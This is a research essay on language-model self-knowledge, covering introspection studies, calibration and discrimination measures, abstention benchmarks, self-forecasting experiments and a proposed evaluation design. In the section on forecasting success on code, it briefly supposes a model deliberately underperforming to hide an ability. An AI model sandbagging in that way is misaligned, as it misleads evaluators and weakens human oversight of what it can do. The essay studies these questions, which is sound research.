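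Confusing the two causes doesn't show that a model has no information about its state. Someone who feels dizzy may be unable to tell whether the cause is illness or a spinning chair, but still knows that they are dizzy. Lindsey's definition allows for this, since the model may register only that a thought is unusual. But Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own states as states, which accuracy alone can't establish. A simple program could be highly accurate if it printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold.

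Naming the injected concept adds less evidence than it seems to. Injecting the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", so a model that notices an anomaly and then says the first word that comes up will often be right. Singh and colleagues cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that models can detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the concept. Lindsey's trials with random patterns fit this account. When the patterns were injected at a higher strength, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no clear pattern.

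Researchers have since looked for the mechanism. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple internal signals and checked that the reports depended on those signals. The parts of the model that detect anomalies also helped report signals that arise without outside interference. This is better evidence than accurate reports alone, but the models were trained for the task, so it remains unclear whether other models have privileged access.

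Together, these experiments suggest that some models can sometimes report that their internal activity is unusual and, with suitable training, can report particular signals. A user who asks a model why it gave an answer can't yet assume that the reply draws on this ability.

### Whether understanding requires self-awareness

Some definitions of understanding include self-awareness. *Bhatt Conjectures* (Bhatt, 2025) begins with a basic definition that leaves it out, under which a system understands a domain if it can recover the truth of any statement about it, however the statement is expressed, and can answer new questions that follow from it. For "extended understanding", the system also needs an internal representation of the domain's causes, an ability to judge the reliability of its own inferences, and subjective experience.

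Bhatt describes the condition on experience as untestable, so nobody could show that a system meets the extended definition as written. The paper is also inconsistent, because Bhatt writes in the conclusion that the definition does not cover experience. The condition on judging one's own inferences is testable and deserves more attention.

An expert mechanic might diagnose 95 of 100 faults correctly and work out faults in unfamiliar engines, yet always put her chance of being right at 50%. She understands engines very well but has poor competence self-knowledge. A novice might get only 10 of the 100 right but be able to say in advance exactly which 10. He knows his limits perfectly but understands little about engines.

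A defender of Bhatt's definition could question whether the expert really understands, because seeing why a faulty switch would leave the gauges dead seems to give her a good reason for confidence. But she could still doubt herself for other reasons, such as having had a teacher who always told her she was wrong. We would still choose her over the novice to repair the car.

The novice could learn from experience which faults are beyond him. He might notice, for example, that he fails whenever a repair involves wiring. That is a useful rule about himself, and he could follow it without knowing what any of the wires do.

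These cases show that neither property logically requires the other, but the two may still tend to occur together. Someone who notices their own mistakes is more likely to correct them and so come to understand a subject. Bhatt presents the definitions as stipulations, so counterexamples can't prove them false, but they do raise a practical problem. A system that fails the extended test might lack an accurate picture of the domain or of itself, and these call for different remedies. Kim avoids this problem by separating structure from self-modelling.

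### What *AwarenessBench* measures

*AwarenessBench* combines many of these abilities in one score. Its 14,381 test items cover 15 functions, grouped under the four headings that Li and colleagues use. The headline score averages the functions under each heading and then averages the four results. The 18 models tested scored between 45.8 and 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

Some of the items are questionnaires. In one set, the model rates itself from 1 to 5 on 18 statements from a psychological scale for people, including one about recognising and accepting one's limitations. The benchmark's designers argue that higher ratings are often evidence of better metacognition, because a person or model without it would lack access to the relevant states. But a model could choose a 5 without that access, because it could have learned from human writing how a thoughtful person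 answers. Without a comparison between the ratings and the model's behaviour, these items only record how it describes itself.

Another set asks about preferences, such as a favourite flower, ten times in separate conversations. The score for a question is the sum of the squared shares of the different answers. A model that says "rose" eight times and "lily" twice gets

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A program that always printed "rose" would get a perfect 1, so the score measures consistency, not whether the model has a self-image. The self-ratings and preference questions together make up about 15% of the headline score (1/12 + 1/16).

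Other items have answers that can be checked, but a model can answer them without introspection. In one task, the model solves a problem containing irrelevant conditions and then lists the conditions it used. Its list is marked against the conditions that were necessary, so it can get full marks by studying the problem again. In another, the model has to tell its own writing from a person's, which any good detector of machine-written text could do without recognising anything as its own.

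The comparison with people also rests on very few kinds of question. *AwarenessBench* reports that the median model was well behind 36 human participants in self-awareness, but the comparison leaves out two of the four self-awareness functions because they didn't suit people. For one of the remaining two, recognising one's own writing, the designers apparently fixed people's score at 100% after a pilot test.

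The paper cites two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, as evidence that awareness is distinct from general ability. Users rate them nearly equally, but their awareness scores differ by 24.2. This figure may be a percentage, but it can't be a difference in points on the full benchmark, where all the scores lie within 20.3 points of each other.

The yes-or-no questions about whether a model can answer correctly come closest to testing competence self-knowledge. The model's score is

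(right answers with a "yes" + wrong answers with a "no") / all questions

When a model says whether it can answer a question, its claim about itself can be checked and found false, unlike its claims in the questionnaires. But a model that answers 20% of the questions correctly and says "no" every time would score 80%, even if it couldn't tell which questions it can answer.

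## Measuring whether a system knows the limits of its competence

Evaluators learn more by asking a model how confident it is in each answer than by asking only whether it can answer. They still have to choose how to score those confidence levels, and each of the usual measures can give a good score to a system that would mislead its users.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, evaluators sort a system's answers into groups with similar confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

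ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |average confidence in group *k* − share right in group *k*|

Here group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* answers.

A and C, two of the four invented systems with the same headline score, both answered 80 of 100 familiar questions and 44 of 100 altered ones correctly. A stated 80% confidence in every answer, while C stated 95% confidence in answers that were nearly all right and 10% or 20% in answers that were mostly wrong.

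On the familiar questions, A's calibration error is zero because its stated confidence and its accuracy are both 80%. On the altered questions, its stated confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 44%, so it is overconfident by 36 percentage points. C's calibration error is zero on both sets.

System A achieved a calibration error of zero by giving the same confidence for every answer, so a system can score zero without being able to recognise its mistakes. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a group of answers, so the measured error depends on how evaluators group them.

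Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

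A perfect system scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. System A scores 0.5 on both sets because every pair is a tie. On the familiar questions, system C has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,216 of them and ties in 368. Counting each tie as half gives (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875. On the altered questions, system C scores 0.914.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If C's confidences on the familiar questions had been 99% and 98% instead of 95% and 20%, its AUROC would still be 0.875, but a user who trusted answers with confidence above 90% would accept all 20 errors.

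### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

For A on the familiar questions, this is (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.16. If every answer in a group has the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

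Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's success rate and the overall rate, so it is large when confidence sorts answers into groups that are mostly right and groups that are mostly wrong. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall success rate, so it doesn't depend on confidence.

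| System and questions | Right | ECE | AUROC | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| C, familiar | 80 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.070 |
| A, altered | 44 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.376 |
| C, altered | 44 | 0 | 0.914 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.246 | 0.073 |

C's Brier score hardly changed between the two sets, although C got 36 fewer of the altered questions right. The altered questions raised the uncertainty, but C's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones even better than before.

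A system with high accuracy can get a good total score even if it lacks self-knowledge. For example, a system that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and always stated 95% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.0475, which is better than C's, without identifying any of its errors. Evaluators therefore learn more from the parts of the score than from the total.

### Metacognitive efficiency

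AUROC also tends to rise with ability at the task itself, because a system with clearer evidence for its answers also has clearer evidence about which ones to doubt. Psychologists correct for this with metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′ from signal detection theory. The quantity d′ measures how well someone separates two kinds of item, such as true and false statements. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relationship between confidence and correctness. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as it should be given the system's ability at the task, and a lower ratio means that it is less informative.

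If the familiar questions had been yes-or-no questions and C had no preference for either answer, getting 80% right would correspond to a d′ of about 1.7. An ideal observer with that d′ who was highly confident on 95% of its right answers, as C was, would also be highly confident on about 82% of its wrong ones. C was highly confident on only 20% of its wrong answers. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 4.2 to match both of C's rates, so C's ratio is 4.2/1.7, or about 2.5.

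A ratio this far above 1 is odd. If the questions were yes-or-no, C could raise its score from 80 to 92 by reversing its 20 doubtful answers, of which only 4 were right. Its confidence would then contain information that it had not used when answering.

The ratio ignores calibration, and it doesn't apply to open-ended questions, where a wrong answer can be anything. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) therefore measures how much information confidence carries about correctness. Over 224,000 trials with four models, the amount varied by a factor of almost two, and accuracy didn't predict it. Like every measure of confidence, this one depends on correct marking. Earlier versions of the paper reported that more accurate models did worse, but that result came largely from an automatic marker biased by the length of answers, and it disappeared after relabelling.

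### Scoring that allows "I don't know"

Users often need a system to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong, but most tests don't reward this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the system a confidence threshold *t* and scoring its answers as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points
- "I don't know" earns 0

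A system with confidence *c* can expect *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.)

On the altered questions, A always states 80%, so at this threshold it answers everything and scores 44 − 3 × 56 = −124. C answers only the 40 questions where it is 95% confident, gets 38 right, and scores 38 − 3 × 2 = 32. Other thresholds give different results:

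| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | A's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −12 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −124 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 20 |

The first row shows ordinary right-or-wrong marking, which gives the two systems the same score. At *t* = 0.9, A's confidence never reaches the threshold, so it answers nothing and scores 0. A system that always declined to answer would also score 0, which is higher than A's score at two of the thresholds. Evaluators therefore need to report how many questions a system answered as well as its score.

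Kalai and colleagues use this scoring to support an argument about why language models state falsehoods confidently:

1. Under right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" earns nothing.
2. A guess has some chance of being right, so it always has a higher expected score.
3. Most influential benchmarks use this marking.
4. Developers optimise models to do well on those benchmarks.
5. So models learn to guess when they are unsure.

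The first two steps are simple arithmetic. For the third, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for declining to answer. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which they argue for but do not test. Some evidence is consistent with it, since models trained with rewards for correct final answers have become less likely to decline. But a model could in principle learn to guess in exams and decline elsewhere, as students do.

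A model that guesses on a test graded only right or wrong may still know its limits, because guessing is the best policy there. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Those answers are better evidence of poor self-knowledge than a wrong answer on an ordinary exam, because the instruction made not answering the right choice.

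### Forecasting, reviewing and declining

Tests of whether a system knows the limits of its competence use four kinds of behaviour: forecasting success before an attempt, stating confidence afterwards, declining to answer, and finding its own errors. These behaviours draw on different information. A system forecasting its success can use only the task and what it knows about itself, while a system judging a finished answer can also check that answer.

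Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, made an early distinction between judging a particular answer and predicting whether one knows the answer at all. They asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, or P(True). They also trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer, or P(IK) for "I know", before seeing any particular answer. The P(True) results were encouraging on a range of tasks. The ability to predict P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated on them.

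Judging a finished answer may require little self-knowledge. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model reviewed wrong answers that it hadn't written. It judged them on their merits, giving a different answer in 75% of cases when the wrong answer was plausible, 93% when it was easy to dismiss and 99% when it was unrelated to the question.

The same study shows that a model can contain information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out. Stated confidence scored 0.655 at predicting which of its own wrong answers the model would detect, while a signal in the model's internal activity scored 0.917 (1 would be perfect). *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.74 when researchers asked the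 model itself. A poor self-report therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, although the effect is the same for a user who sees only the report.

### Forecasting success on code

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how well models predict their own success. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their forecasts were better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from those they failed. Newer Claude models did better than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

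In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row and could accept or decline each one. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar, the same scoring as at *t* = 0.5. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted its own successes would earn 50 cents per offer. The model saw the results of its earlier attempts before each new decision.

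Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing. Claude had become more cautious, and its existing ability to tell which tasks it could do was then enough to make a profit. Its AUROC had not improved, so that ability was no better than before. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. Their decisions were approximately rational given those forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts were the main problem.

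In the third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks and gave a new forecast after every tool call. Only four had significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first step, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would solve.

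In the first two experiments, the researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning because a model could have used it to solve a short task before predicting whether it would succeed. The third experiment allowed reasoning, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. These tasks had no human baseline, but Barkan and colleagues cite work on trivia questions and drawings in which models discriminated about as well as people or better.

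These forecasts also matter for safety. To hide an ability by deliberately scoring at a set level below its true one, a model would need to predict which questions it could answer. If it overestimated itself, it would answer fewer questions correctly than planned and score below that level.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Later models are still overconfident on long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where leading models succeeded 23% to 44% of the time. Gemini's forecasts of success before starting a task averaged 99%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful tasks gave less than a 30% chance.

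Broken tasks may explain some of the failures, since OpenAI's later audit found that about 34% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. But even if every broken task had counted as a success, the best success rate would have been about 78%, far below Gemini's average forecast. The best-calibrated estimates came from adversarial review, in which a model looks for faults in its finished work. This makes the model better at reviewing its work but doesn't show that it can predict failure in advance.

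For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. They verified the successes with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, although some proofs relied on geometric facts that Lean's library couldn't yet express.

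The model forecast an average success rate of 61.7% on the remaining 87 problems and settled 9 of them, or 10.3%. Its calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. But its forecasts ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 3 of the 8 problems it had rated between 80% and 89%, but only 2 of the 42 it had rated below 60%. A mathematician could use such forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to judge how likely a problem was to be settled.

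The discrimination result is uncertain because there were only 9 successes, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.1, and several of them came from linked problems solved by the same method. The overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance, but it was measured on problems the model had picked because it thought it could solve them. Anyone who chooses problems this way tends to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated.

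Calibration error can also fall from one generation of models to the next just because accuracy rises. This matters especially on very hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, where evaluators ask the model how confident it is in each answer and calculate calibration error as well as accuracy. A model that always states 80% confidence and gets 10% of answers right has a calibration error of 70 points. If its successor also always states 80% but gets 50% right, the error falls to 30 points, although neither model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A lower calibration error on such a test is therefore evidence of better self-knowledge only if discrimination also improves, or if the model lowers its confidence on harder questions.

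### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. In one question, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises or are about matters of opinion or events after the model's training. The researchers also deleted necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems.

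They tested 20 models and measured how often each one declined to answer when it should have. The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than their counterparts without that training, even in mathematics and science. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them decline less. In a separate comparison of training stages, declining also fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The language model that judged whether a response counted as declining agreed with people 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

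A model that fails to decline a question may still have detected the problem with it. In *AbstentionBench*, reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to decline it. A carefully written system prompt made models in *AbstentionBench* decline more often, which suggests that the failure comes partly from how training has taught them to respond when they are uncertain.

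These tests may also not measure self-knowledge at all. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and Guo (2023) tested self-knowledge with SelfAware, an earlier set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that its labels don't depend on the system being tested. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labelled unanswerable for any model or person, so recognising it as unanswerable takes reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

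The objection applies to much of *AbstentionBench* too. If a question asks for a dog's drug dose without giving the dog's weight, no vet could answer it either, so a model that asks for the weight has understood the question but hasn't shown that it knows its own limits. The questions about recent events are an exception, because the right response depends on when the model's training ended. Noticing a missing fact is very useful to users, but a model that can do this could still be unable to tell which solvable problems are beyond it.

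### Whether a question just looks hard

Even with answerable questions, a system can forecast its errors from how hard each question looks. Suppose a system takes a test of 50 science questions and 50 history questions, and gets 45 of the science questions and 15 of the history questions right. Forecasting a 90% chance of a correct answer for every science question and 30% for every history question would give a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.81. These forecasts use only the subject of the question and the system's past results, so an outsider could make them equally well.

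The main confound in studies of competence self-knowledge is that features of the question can predict whether a model will answer correctly. Seo and colleagues found such shortcuts in several datasets. Some subjects are much harder for a given model than others, and a question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. A predictor that relies on these cues can do well on a familiar dataset and fail on a new one.

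Seo and colleagues estimate the contribution of self-knowledge by subtraction:

effect of self-knowledge ≈ accuracy with all information − accuracy with question information alone

If a model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.85 in the example above, subtracting the AUROC obtained from the subject alone would leave only 0.04. This is a cautious estimate of what the model's self-knowledge adds, because the forecasts might draw on both a person's obscurity and the model's lack of information about them. These clues overlap, and all of the overlap is counted as coming from the question.

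It is also debatable whether knowing that one is weak in history counts as self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues treat it as knowledge of the question, but if most systems do well in history and this one doesn't, it has learned a crude fact about itself. Systems C and D scored the same on familiar questions, but on an identical set of altered questions C scored 44 and D scored 80. Forecasts based only on how hard the questions looked would have been the same for both systems. Yet C stated low confidence on 60 questions and D on 20, and both were well calibrated. Their forecasts must therefore have drawn on something specific to each system, even if only its track record.

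How difficult a question appears to a model does not always predict whether the model will get it wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models rated the difficulty of exam questions, and most models' ratings predicted their own errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. The study was about difficulty for students, so this is weak evidence about how well the models would do if asked about themselves.

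Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked each model to rank four questions by how hard it would find them, then compared the ranking with the model's later errors and the length of its answers. Larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs of questions correctly and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning models did no better than others. The study had no outside predictor for comparison, so even the 70% may reflect only a general sense of which questions are hard.

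In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models with a game instead of relying on self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and it aims to get the team as many correct answers as possible. A model that knows its limits should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these decisions with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly before. To account for difficulty, he controlled statistically for subject, length, human difficulty ratings and, for some models, the model's own guess about how many educated people would know the answer.

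The remaining partial correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Many of the models showed some effect, and newer ones tended to show more, but few showed it on all four sets. For models whose answer probabilities are available, those probabilities were a better predictor of decisions to delegate, with correlations of up to almost 0.5. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, so their results may understate their self-knowledge.

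### Asking another model

Controls of this kind remove only the difficulty cues that a researcher thinks of. A more general control, taken from tests of introspection, is to check whether an outsider (another model, or a classifier shown only the question) can predict the system's errors as well as the system itself can.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer questions from the MMLU benchmark correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

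The near tie in the first comparison is less informative than it looks because Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. Measures such as AUROC are more useful because such a program would score no better than chance on them. Xiao and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on this one result, since they also found little sign of an advantage for self-prediction in other model families or without training.

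One model's internal activity may predict another model's errors well only because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's errors on questions, using the internal activity each question produced in either that model or another. On complete test sets, the other model's activity was generally about as useful as the model's own. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so activity that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's too.

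They then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5% for all three models. It still had no advantage in mathematics. A plausible reason is that whether a model remembers a fact depends on its particular training, whereas the difficulty of a calculation can largely be judged from the problem itself.

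The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret. On these selected questions, any sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that the first one will fail, so a classifier that had learned to rely on such signs would make wrong predictions. The result is good evidence that models have some information of their own about what they remember, but the test may exaggerate how much. Although a classifier can extract this information from a model, the model may be unable to use it when asked how confident it is.

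### Training for calibration

Developers can train models to state better confidences, and the Brier score is a natural reward. If an agent's true chance of success is *p* and it states *c*, then

expected reward = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

The reward is highest when *c* = *p*, so a system cannot gain by exaggerating. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this kind for single answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended it to tasks with many steps. At each step, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose an action and stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed.

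Training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 in three text-based environments, including an online shop. Much of this gain could have come from cues unrelated to self-knowledge, because a predictor given only the number of steps and the output length scored 0.79–0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two cues, the trained model still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained one was near chance.

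Training on live attempts reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in one environment. To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared its confidence across different tasks and across repeated attempts at the same task. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, and showed only some early signs of this ability in one environment. The agent had mainly learned which kinds of task were too hard for it. An outside observer with the same records might learn this too, but the knowledge is still useful for deciding when to call a person.

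Hathidara trained the model separately on each environment, so the results leave open whether such training holds on unfamiliar material. Xiao and colleagues tested this more directly by training one small model on the past results of eight models, including its own. It predicted errors better than models trained on a single system's results, and it also worked for models whose results it had not been trained on, including larger ones. It transferred less well to a new dataset, where it needed results from about 5% of the new questions to correct its calibration.

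We would expect the opposite from self-knowledge. A system that knows its own limits should be able to apply that knowledge to new subjects, but it should be of little use for predicting other systems. A predictor that transfers easily between models and less easily between subjects has mostly learned which questions are hard. Seo and colleagues found that predictors that relied more on information from inside the model held up better on new kinds of question, which gives some reason to expect better from other methods. To show that training has produced self-knowledge, researchers would need to train a model on one range of subjects, test it on another where the usual signs of difficulty no longer apply, and check that it predicts its own errors better than an outside predictor with the same records.

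## Designs that measure all three properties together

Evaluators can test all three properties with one set of problems if each problem comes in several versions and the system assesses itself on every version. Such a test can also show whether the system notices when a change makes a problem too hard for it, which separate tests of understanding and self-knowledge could miss.

### Three versions of each problem

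The design starts with families of problems. Each family has a familiar version, a version with a changed surface and a version with one rule changed:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A customer buys three notebooks at 4 dollars each and pays with 20 dollars. How much change does she get? | 8 dollars |
| Changed surface | A van has 20 litres of fuel and uses 4 litres on each of three trips. How much fuel is left? | 8 litres |
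| Changed rule | The customer buys the same three notebooks in a shop that gives away every third one. How much change does she get? | 12 dollars |

A system that has only learned the usual answer will answer 8 to the last problem. The versions use the same numbers here for easy comparison, but in a real test the numbers should differ so that the answer to one version doesn't help with another. The controls for changed tasks still apply, such as a comprehension check on how many notebooks the customer pays for.

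Results on the changed surface help to explain failures on the changed rule. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models answered well-known probability problems almost perfectly but did much worse when a different story disguised the same structure. If evaluators had tested these models only on familiar problems and changed rules, they might have blamed the new rule for failures that any unfamiliar story would have caused.

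### Four responses to each version

The system first reads the problem and forecasts its chance of answering correctly, without solving it. The instruction not to solve the problem is hard to enforce. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) analysed yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 leading models on six benchmarks. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed. Mathematical reasoning seemed to be an exception, but only because reasoning models had tried to solve the problem when asked about their confidence. Evaluators can limit this by turning off reasoning for the forecast, or by asking for one forecast about a large group of problems.

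In a new session, the system answers the problem or declines. The evaluators tell it the scoring in advance, including the penalty for a wrong answer. If it declines, they ask again in another session and require an answer, because otherwise they can't tell whether declining was the right choice. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) used forced answers in this way. Some models' ratings of a task beforehand helped predict how well they would do, especially when the ratings covered more than confidence, such as the effort required. But those models didn't use this information when deciding whether to decline, so testing a model's forecasts doesn't replace testing whether it declines when it should.

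Some families could also include a problem with no solution. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs sound problems with flawed twins and counts a joint success only if a model solves the sound one and rejects the flawed one, so a model that rejects everything earns no joint successes. When the prompt included a warning, 39 of 45 pairs across five models were joint successes.

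After answering, the system states how confident it is that the answer is right. If this stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the forecast did, the system learned something from the attempt.

Finally, in a fresh session, the system receives the problem and its finished answer and reports whether the answer contains an error. This separate review is necessary because a model may not notice mistakes as it makes them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that the confidence models stated while working through a problem rarely reflected their errors. Evaluators should include correct answers in the review, because otherwise a system that always reported an error would catch every one. They could also show some answers without the working, since the dice study found signs that wrong arguments written by one model are especially persuasive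 to other models, probably because they resemble correct ones in style and structure.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, uses a simple measure that suits both declining and reviewing:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

On the familiar questions, the invented system C marked 16 of its 20 wrong answers and 4 of its 80 right ones as doubtful. If it withdrew all of these, it would score 75 points, which is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn (80%) minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn (5%). System A, which gave every answer the same confidence, would withdraw everything or nothing and score zero. Cacioli tested 20 leading models on 524 items and found both of these extremes as well as selective withdrawal. The models that ranked high for accuracy tended to rank low for distinguishing their right answers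 from their wrong ones, possibly because the few errors an accurate model makes are harder to notice.

### What different results would support

The percentages in this table are invented. Each cell with three figures gives them in the order familiar, changed surface, changed rule.

| Right answers | Average forecast | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 89%, 87% | 90%, 88%, 86%, and higher on right answers than on wrong ones | All three properties, within this domain |
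| 90%, 89%, 87% | 89% on every problem | Performance and understanding, but no knowledge of which answers are wrong |
| 90%, 88%, 50% | 90%, 88%, 52% | Skill that depends on the usual rule, in a system that recognises this limit |
| 90%, 88%, 50% | 90%, 89%, 88% | Skill that depends on the usual rule, in a system that doesn't recognise this limit |
| 90%, 55%, 50% | 90%, 88%, 87% | Skill that depends on familiar wording, in a system that doesn't recognise this limit |
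| 30%, 29%, 27% | 30%, 29%, 27%, and higher on right answers than on wrong ones | Poor performance with good self-knowledge; the small gaps say little about understanding, because there was little skill to transfer |
| 90%, 60%, 88% | Any | Ambiguous: the new story may be unclear or harder than the original |
| 90%, 88%, 50%, and the system fails the comprehension check | Any | Ambiguous: the system may have misread the new rule or been unable to apply it |
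| 99%, 99%, 98% | 98% on every problem | Ambiguous about self-knowledge: there are too few errors to predict |
| 90%, 88%, 50% | 90%, 88%, 52%, but an outsider predicts the errors equally well | Ambiguous: the system may know only which problems look hard |

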